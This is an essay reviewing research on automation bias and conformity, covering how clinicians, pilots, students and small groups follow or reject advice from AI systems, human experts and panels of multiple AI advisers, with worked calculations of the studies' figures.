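People also move towards almost any opinion they have just heard, whoever gave it. To show that machines influence people more than humans do, researchers must also present the same advice as coming from a human. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of this kind with hospital physicians who teach internal medicine. The physicians adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI system or a human specialist. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary advice-taking.

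### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw a program's diagnosis and could change their own. They disagreed with the program in 499 of 1,300 assessments and gave way in 395 of those, or 79%. That sounds like excessive deference, but it depends on how often the program was right:

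| | Clinician accepted the advice | Clinician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Justified reliance: 379 | Unjustified rejection: at most 71 |
| **Advice was wrong** | Unjustified reliance: 16 | Justified rejection: at least 33 |

The figures for rejected advice are limits because the clinician's final diagnosis was wrong in 71 of those cases, and the program may have been wrong in some of them too. Still, the program must have been right in at least 76% of the disagreements, so accepting 79% of its advice was reasonable. The same acceptance rate would have been a serious problem if the program had been right half the time.

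Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are more informative than one overall rate. These clinicians accepted at least 84% of the right advice that contradicted them and at most 33% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A person who accepted 79% of both would have the same overall rate but no ability to tell them apart. Accepting wrong advice is also not always automation bias, because some of it would have fooled a careful checker.

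Wrong advice is rare when a machine is good, so researchers who want to measure how people respond to it usually plant errors.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment she ran with Mosier and Mark Burdick to test whether people check less when a machine is also checking. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red.

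Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. The control group, which had no aid, missed an average of 0.18, so the gauges were not simply too hard to watch. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. There is no control figure for these commission errors, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

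Students with the aid responded correctly to 83.0 of the 88 events that it handled correctly, compared with 71.9 for the control group. Over all 100 events, they gave 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for the control group.

These totals give a rough idea of how bad an aid could be before it stopped being useful. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on each event it handled properly, and lowered it by about 52 points on each event it mishandled. If $e$ is the share of events it mishandles, the gains and losses balance when

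$$0.13(1-e) = 0.52e,$$

which gives $e = 0.2$. An aid that mishandled more than one event in five would do net harm if students kept trusting it as much as they did here. They would probably trust it less. The calculation also treats every event as equally important, although one missed engine warning could outweigh many routine successes.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that many of them relied on the aid to save effort, rather than because they thought its judgment was better than their own.

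### Radiologists with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists, who have training and their own opinion of the case, would still follow a machine's wrong advice. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

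| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists were less likely to follow bad advice, but they still sometimes did. The least experienced were especially likely to follow advice that exaggerated how suspicious an image was.

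The drop in accuracy overstates the harm, because the radiologists never rated the same images without advice. Some would have chosen the wrong category on their own, since neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the system was simulated and that its error rate, 12 in 40, was unusual. Only five radiologists were in the most experienced group. Other radiologists have been harder to mislead. In a study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations about a third of the time.

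Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial program's errors and did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the program and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, the more dangerous kind for a patient. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less intensively when they used the program.

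The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the readers' rate of correct all-clears rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the program had marked three places. The number of readers who wrongly marked something on it fell from six to two when they could see the program's marks. The readers may have become less willing to act on their own suspicions about areas the program had left unmarked, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

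The researchers want vendors to focus on making such programs miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. They add that this improvement should not put more marks on the images, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. The exact figures are a poor guide to daily practice because the two readings always came in the same order and the program erred in a large share of cases, 28 of 60.

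### Doctors with a chatbot's advice

An LLM can justify a wrong answer in fluent prose, which might make the answer harder to reject than a number or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

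Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its mistakes may have been even larger.

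The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even though it outperforms human judgment.

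Something similar may happen in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women. As in the unit that Lehnen and colleagues studied, a flag from either of two radiologists or from the program sent a scan to discussion, where the program's result served as advice. The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but 4.6% of those flagged by the program alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the program.

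Selection explains part of that difference. If radiologists recall only the most alarming of the program's flags, many of the recalled women will have cancer even if the other flags are worthless. Multiplying the two rates avoids some of this problem. For every 1,000 women flagged by the program alone, the discussion led to about ten cancer diagnoses, compared with about five for every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist alone. Per 1,000 women flagged, the radiologists therefore found twice as many cancers among the program's flags while recalling a third as many women. This suggests that they were too sceptical of the program, but only cancers that appear later among the women they sent home could confirm it.

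Rejecting advice successfully takes skill as well as confidence. In the ear study, junior and senior residents rejected contradictory advice about equally often (juniors in 20% of cases, seniors in 16%). When they rejected it, the seniors' final diagnosis was right 47% of the time and the juniors' only 17% of the time. Encouraging the juniors to be more independent would probably have made their diagnoses less accurate.

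### Accepting only welcome advice

A person may also follow a machine's advice only when it confirms what they already believe. Measuring just how often people follow advice can miss this pattern.

Suppose a benefits officer distrusts immigrants. A program reviews 100 claims from immigrants and 100 from other people, and in each group it recommends investigating 50 and clearing 50. For immigrants, the officer accepts 45 of the recommendations to investigate and 25 of those to clear. For everyone else, the officer accepts 25 of the recommendations to investigate and 45 of those to clear. The acceptance rate is 70% in both groups, but the officer investigates 70 immigrants and 30 other people. To notice the difference, an auditor would have to separate the recommendations by group and by whether they were to investigate or to clear. The officer could also cite the program's advice to defend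 45 of the 70 investigations of immigrants.

When advice confirms what someone already believes, that belief may itself have come from a machine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In every group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

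The 105 physicians in the final sample gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. They followed the label so closely that, on average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. Following the label was sensible at first, when they had no other information, but it became a problem because it limited the evidence that could have shown them the label was wrong.

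In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, but physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to notice that it was useless. Feedback on outcomes therefore does not guarantee that people will correct a bad adviser.

### What tips people one way or the other

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found more automation bias when a machine recommended a specific action than when it only supported the person's analysis. Parasuraman and Manzey also found more bias when the machine did not indicate its confidence in each case. A heavy workload increases the bias, but people show it even when they have only one task.

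In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs improved the performance of less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Less experienced people may therefore also be more easily misled by bad advice. But Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. After long experience with a reliable machine, people may come to see checking as a waste of effort.

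Organizations also teach their members whether to rely on machines or on people. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's training and procedures leaned towards trusting the machine, and the Navy's towards trusting the crew. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

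Legal risk can also encourage doctors to defer to a machine. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the radiologist had overruled an AI system that flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the system had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan whenever the software raises an alarm, even a doubtful one. The same pressure doesn't apply when the software finds nothing, because a doctor who orders a scan anyway runs little risk of a lawsuit.

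### Which remedies work

Training has had limited success. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared three kinds of training. Students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Students who were told that they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group learned about automation bias itself, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, a real improvement but still more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member had any effect on either kind of error.

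This fits the result from Pakistan, where 20 hours of training did not stop physicians from following planted errors. But all the physicians had taken the training, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

Thomas Dratsch proposes several safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including making people feel accountable. Skitka's finding about students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility gives this idea some support, but it is only a correlation. The mock-jury experiments show how accountability can backfire. If people expect blame for disagreeing with a machine, holding them accountable will make them agree with it. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the system's error rate, so what a court hears about a machine may affect how freely doctors can overrule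 it.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families, with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

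The lights can only warn of errors that the three other LLMs detect. Researchers planted the errors in this trial, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. But Kim and colleagues found that when LLMs make errors of their own, they often make the same ones, and a mistake that all of them shared would get a green light. A physician who had learned to rely on the lights might then check even less.

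Explaining the advice might help, since it gives people something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, using GPT-4 advice that contained the model's own errors rather than planted ones. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Those who saw only an answer or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained little or nothing.

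Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time, and those who saw a bare answer 25% to 31%. The reasoning therefore prevented these errors no better than giving no explanation. Its advantage came partly from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare answer. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared.

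Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from the errors of a deliberately biased image-reading system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the system's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing as well as easier to refute.

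The remaining remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This makes them look at the evidence at least once, which directly addresses the weak form of automation bias, but they may become attached to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

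The clinicians in the ear study were more willing to change their minds. They judged each image before seeing the program's diagnosis, and corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing it. They switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after contradictory advice in only 13 cases. The program was usually right when it disagreed with them, so we can't infer much from these figures about how they would have coped with a less accurate one. But because the study recorded their first judgments, it could count both the corrections and the new errors, which a hospital or court can't do if it keeps only the final decision.

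## Whether groups resist a machine's opinion better than individuals

Hospitals use second readers and airlines use co-pilots partly because two people should miss fewer problems than one. If each misses a third of the problems, and they do so independently, only a ninth will get past both. But when both rely on the same machine and it flags nothing, both have the same reason to stop looking, which makes them more likely to miss the same problems. Researchers have tested this mostly with machines as advisers.

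### Two people in the cockpit

In Skitka's second flight experiment, 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In each pair, one randomly chosen student was the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

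Earlier research gave reasons to expect groups to do either better or worse than individuals. People often try harder when others are present, but they tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many mistakes as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

The pairs did no better than the single students. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference to either figure. A student working alone at that average would miss about 31% of the events. If the two members of a pair had watched independently, both would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would have been hard to overlook with 96 crews.

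The experiment may still understate how much a second person helps. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do and could not press the buttons, so one who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up before the pilot acted on it. But real colleagues have other work too, and may also hesitate to interrupt.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published account of the crew experiment, links automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort. Training on the bias reduced only commission errors, perhaps because an instruction from the machine reminds a trained person to check it, while the absence of an instruction gives no such reminder. A second person who is also waiting for the machine's instruction doesn't provide that reminder either.

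NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots in crews of two, who made the same kinds of error. Experience of working in a crew therefore did not eliminate automation bias. But no pilots flew alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the crews did better than single pilots would have.

### Groups that talk before deciding

The cockpit task left little to discuss. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used one closer to a court's work. Online participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. As advice, they also saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial risk program that several American states have used. Some participants worked alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. COMPAS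 was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool.

| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the right prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

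In the chat logs, some groups began with the program's answer and spent the discussion on whether it made sense. Others used it to settle arguments, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This may explain why the groups followed the program so often.

A rough calculation suggests that this habit could account for most of the difference. Participants who dropped out had left 43 of the 92 groups with only two members. Suppose that each member was as ready to follow the program as a person working alone, that groups of three went with their majority, and that pairs who disagreed went with the program. A pair would then reject wrong advice only if both members rejected it. Across all the groups, the share of wrong advice followed would be

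$$\frac{43\,(1-0.47^2) + 49\,(3\times 0.53^2 - 2\times 0.53^3)}{92} \approx 0.65.$$

The same calculation for correct advice gives 77%. Both figures are close to the actual 68% and 76%. Comparing pairs with groups of three would test this explanation. If it is correct, many groups in effect made their adviser a member with the deciding vote. A jury that must agree and is tired of arguing would be tempted to do the same.

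Groups sometimes overruled the program. When they did so correctly, their members were slightly more confident than individuals who had correctly overruled it (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that a group follows the machine when all its members are unsure, and rejects it when one member is certain. This would protect a group from the machine's errors only if members who are certain tend to be right.

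The make-up of the group may matter too. Before the experiment, participants had predicted reoffending without the program, which showed how much weight each gave to the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. In thirteen groups, the members had weighed these factors in clearly different ways. These groups agreed with the program in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups, but were no more accurate. Thirteen groups are too few to establish an effect of make-up, but the result fits the tendency of mixed juries to discuss evidence differently without reaching better verdicts.

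Discussion seemed to narrow a racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was about two points. Groups and individuals differed significantly on only this one of seven fairness measures, so the result needs to be replicated.

These groups were made up of strangers who chatted anonymously by text and earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. They saw the program's answer before forming their own, and no group made predictions without it. A jury that discussed the case first might be harder to sway.

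### Two reasons to go along with others

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put people in a room with seven to nine others and asked them to compare the lengths of lines. The others were secretly working for him and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that participants agreed with the group about 32% of the time when it was wrong, and only about 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer.

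In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two causes of such conformity. In informational conformity, people take others' opinions as evidence and come to believe them. In normative conformity, they go along with others to gain approval or avoid rejection. Someone who conforms only for approval should return to their own opinion when nobody is watching, so researchers can distinguish the two by comparing public and private answers.

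Normative pressure should be weaker from a machine than from people, because few jurors will regard a program as one of their own or expect to deal with it again. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that such pressure can grow when people expect to keep dealing with each other. It also depends on whose approval is at stake. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which people publicly conformed 58% of the time when the others belonged to their own social group and 8% when they did not.

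Experiments on whether people conform to robots have given mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots replaced Asch's human group, but Salomons and colleagues found it with a different set-up. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to robots while adults tended to resist.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine influence on moral questions. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's opinion. Each participant in a second group joined a video call with six people working for the researchers, four of whom spoke before the participant. The other two groups heard a robotic voice that they believed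 came from an AI system, although a researcher was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only answers, and the other heard answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against accepted moral opinion.

Explained AI answers moved people about as much as the human majority did. On the study's scale, lower scores mean more conformity, and the averages were 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with explained AI answers and 1.56 with unexplained ones. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

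Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote an answer on their own form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the participant wrote. With AI, the figure was 0.8% for unexplained answers and 2.6% for explained ones. So participants often agreed with the human group only for appearances, but hardly ever did so with AI. One participant said afterwards that a crowd might judge them, but questioned what AI could do to them.

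Venerina and colleagues conclude that the explanations changed what people really thought, and that the change may last beyond the conversation. The first claim is plausible, but the experiment did not test the second, because participants wrote their answers straight after speaking. The experiment also compared six people who gave no reasons with one machine that did. Six people who explained themselves might have changed private opinions as well.

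The paper also leaves unclear whether its conformity scores come from the spoken or the written answers. If they come from the spoken ones, much of the human majority's influence disappeared when participants answered in writing, and the explained AI answers had more effect than the human majority on what people believed.

A secret ballot lets jurors escape pressure from each other, but it gives little protection from a machine's bad argument, because a juror who has accepted the argument will vote the same way in private. For the same reason, comparing public and private votes would not reveal the argument's influence.

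A machine can still cause normative pressure through the people around it. In Chiang and colleagues' chatrooms, some members kept reposting the program's answer, and the researchers suggest that others may have felt pressure to agree with those members. The radiologist who fears a lawsuit for overruling the software is also worried about human disapproval. On a jury, a program's opinion could create similar pressure once one or two jurors took its side.

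### A judge's opinion against a machine's

Japanese lay judges help decide sentences as well as verdicts, so they might one day hear advice on a sentence from both a professional judge and an AI system. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whose advice people would follow. Its two online experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants. About half were excluded for answering at least one of three attention questions wrongly, which left 787 and 860.

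Each participant read about a murder and chose a sentence alone, on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

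Watamura and colleagues found that it made no significant difference who had recommended which sentence. They had expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, since understanding these seems to call for human sympathy. The circumstances themselves mattered a great deal. The average score was 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the other wife, and 3.6 and 6.0 for the two sons.

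The researchers take this to mean that people deferred to the judge and the AI equally, but it could also mean that people ignored both. If each adviser moved the sentence two points towards its own recommendation, the two effects would cancel out, and the scores would look the same as if neither had any influence. Adding a group that received no advice would not settle this, because its scores would be the same in either case. The researchers would need some participants to hear from only one adviser, or to hear both recommend the same sentence.

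Other studies have found some preference for humans. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues about a robbery and killing. People took account of sentencing requests from both human experts and AI, but relied more on the experts for heavier sentences. In another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, people rated a human judge's decisions as procedurally fairer than a robot judge's.

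The judge in the Japanese experiments also appeared only as a line of text. On a real court, lay members may defer to a professional judge who sits at the table and leads the discussion. The experiments removed nearly everything that might produce normative conformity, so at most they compare the judge and the AI as sources of information.

### Several machines at once

A single machine cannot recreate the unanimous group in Asch's experiment, but several machines might. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was a simple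 prediction program that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and an LLM put the program's reasons into ordinary language.

In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. For reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one adviser in any task, although Condorcet's theorem predicts a clear gain if errors are independent. The programs had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes.

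People followed the advisers far more readily when all of them agreed. With three advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba looked at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous | Switched when the majority was right: one dissenter | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: one dissenter |
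|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the advisers were unanimous and wrong about someone's income, people gave up a correct answer about four times in five. A dissenter made them much more likely to keep it, but also less likely to accept a correction when their own answer was wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority opinions because these reduce the pressure to conform, but their results with five advisers suggest that doing so can also make people less accurate. In the reoffending task, people who had first disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right 67% of the time, compared with 37% when one of the five advisers dissented. Asch measured conformity only on trials where the majority was wrong, so an ally could only help. But advisers are often right, and a dissenter then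 gives people an excuse to ignore good advice. Some of the gap may also come from the cases themselves, since the researchers did not choose when the programs would disagree, and unanimous panels probably had the easier cases.

Advice was least useful when the panel split three to two. People's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones in any of the tasks, and their confidence fell significantly in two of them. Such splits occur only on a panel of five, which may help explain why five advisers were no better than three.

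The researchers gave three-adviser panels faces, names and a conversational style to see whether people would conform more to advisers that seemed human. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the majority. Some participants may have felt pressure, including one who found an adviser called William "a bit pushy". But average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, whether or not the advisers looked human. People seem to have treated agreement among the programs mainly as evidence.

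In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern when 127 British and American participants chatted with three LLM agents. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one agent opposed them and two took their side. This is weak evidence for the value of dissent, because most of the agents in the second case agreed with the participant from the start.

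Opinions on values, such as policy preferences, changed less. This seems to conflict with Venerina and colleagues' results on moral dilemmas, but people may have more settled opinions about public policy than about whom to sacrifice in a hypothetical accident.

In a third version, the two supportive agents changed sides one after the other. Some participants grew more confident as the agents converged, as if evidence were accumulating, although agreement alone adds none. Others became suspicious because the agents had switched without explaining why. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their first opinion.

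That suspicion is often reasonable. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many agents on the same source of data, so the number that agree does not indicate whether they are right. Lee and Lee propose that software should show when agents share sources or repeat the same evidence. A juror who read five matching opinions would need to know whether they came from five different systems or five copies of one.

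## What happens when a machine joins the discussion

Panel members talk partly to share facts. One juror may remember a time of day that the others have forgotten, and one doctor on a hospital committee may know something about the patient that isn't in the file. Hidden profile tasks test how well groups share facts by giving each member too few to find the right choice alone.

Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. Ann has six strengths and Ben has three, all equally important. Everyone knows all three of Ben's strengths, but each person knows only two of Ann's, and no two people know the same ones. Each person sees Ben ahead by three to two, so without discussion all three would vote for Ben. If they pooled their facts, Ann would win by six to three.

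Talking does not reliably bring out the missing facts. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a strength of Ann's comes up 30% of the time, because only one person can mention it. The chance that at least one of the three mentions a given strength of Ben's is

$$1 - (1-0.3)^3 \approx 0.66.$$

On average, the group hears about two of Ben's three strengths and fewer than two of Ann's six.

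*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes other reasons why groups fail. People tend to bargain over the choices they arrived with instead of exchanging facts. They also rely more on facts that someone else can confirm, and nobody else can confirm a strength of Ann's that only one person knows about.

### A machine that holds the missing facts

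Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams were all human, and others included an AI member based on ChatGPT, which was given either all the facts or only some of them. The AI member's role was closest to an adviser's.

Teams whose AI member had all the facts chose more accurately than all-human teams, but teams whose AI member had only some of them did not. In videos and chat logs, teams appeared to trust the fully informed AI member and use its information well, but to be suspicious and critical of the partly informed one. Some of that suspicion was sensible, because in a hidden profile task any member who has only some of the facts is likely to favour the wrong choice.

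The fully informed AI member could have solved the task without the team, so its success is unsurprising. An LLM on a jury might have a similar but smaller advantage, because it could search the whole transcript while the jurors relied on memory. The jurors, having all heard the testimony, would be better able to check the LLM than these teams were to check their AI member.

Help of this kind seems to work better early in a discussion. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan gave teams a product development task and a chatbot that shared critical facts in either the first or the second half of the discussion. Teams made better decisions when the chatbot shared the facts in the first half. By the second half, a group may have settled on a favourite, and people tend to discount facts that count against it.

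### Facilitators that do not know the answer

On most real panels, nobody can give a machine all the relevant facts in advance. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, therefore tested a facilitator that had no facts of its own. They recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city had six more good points than bad points, and the runner-up had two more. But the researchers divided the facts among the members so that the runner-up looked best to each of them.

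Some groups had no help, and others saw a single reminder to share information. The remaining groups had a facilitator, either an extra participant or GPT-4o, with instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| Help for the group | Every member shared a fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
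|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups helped by the LLM mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, mainly because the quietest members contributed more. The LLM addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. But the LLM did not measurably improve the decisions. A rough 95% interval for its effect on the rate of choosing the best city runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 7.

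Many groups chose the wrong city even after they had shared enough facts to identify the best one. In 63% of the groups with an LLM, a simple count of the good and bad points in the chat would have identified the best city, but only 23% chose it. In Alsobay and colleagues' model of these choices, a point in the runner-up's favour carried almost twice as much weight as a point in the best city's favour. Everyone had arrived with a reason to prefer the runner-up, and collecting more facts did not remove that preference.

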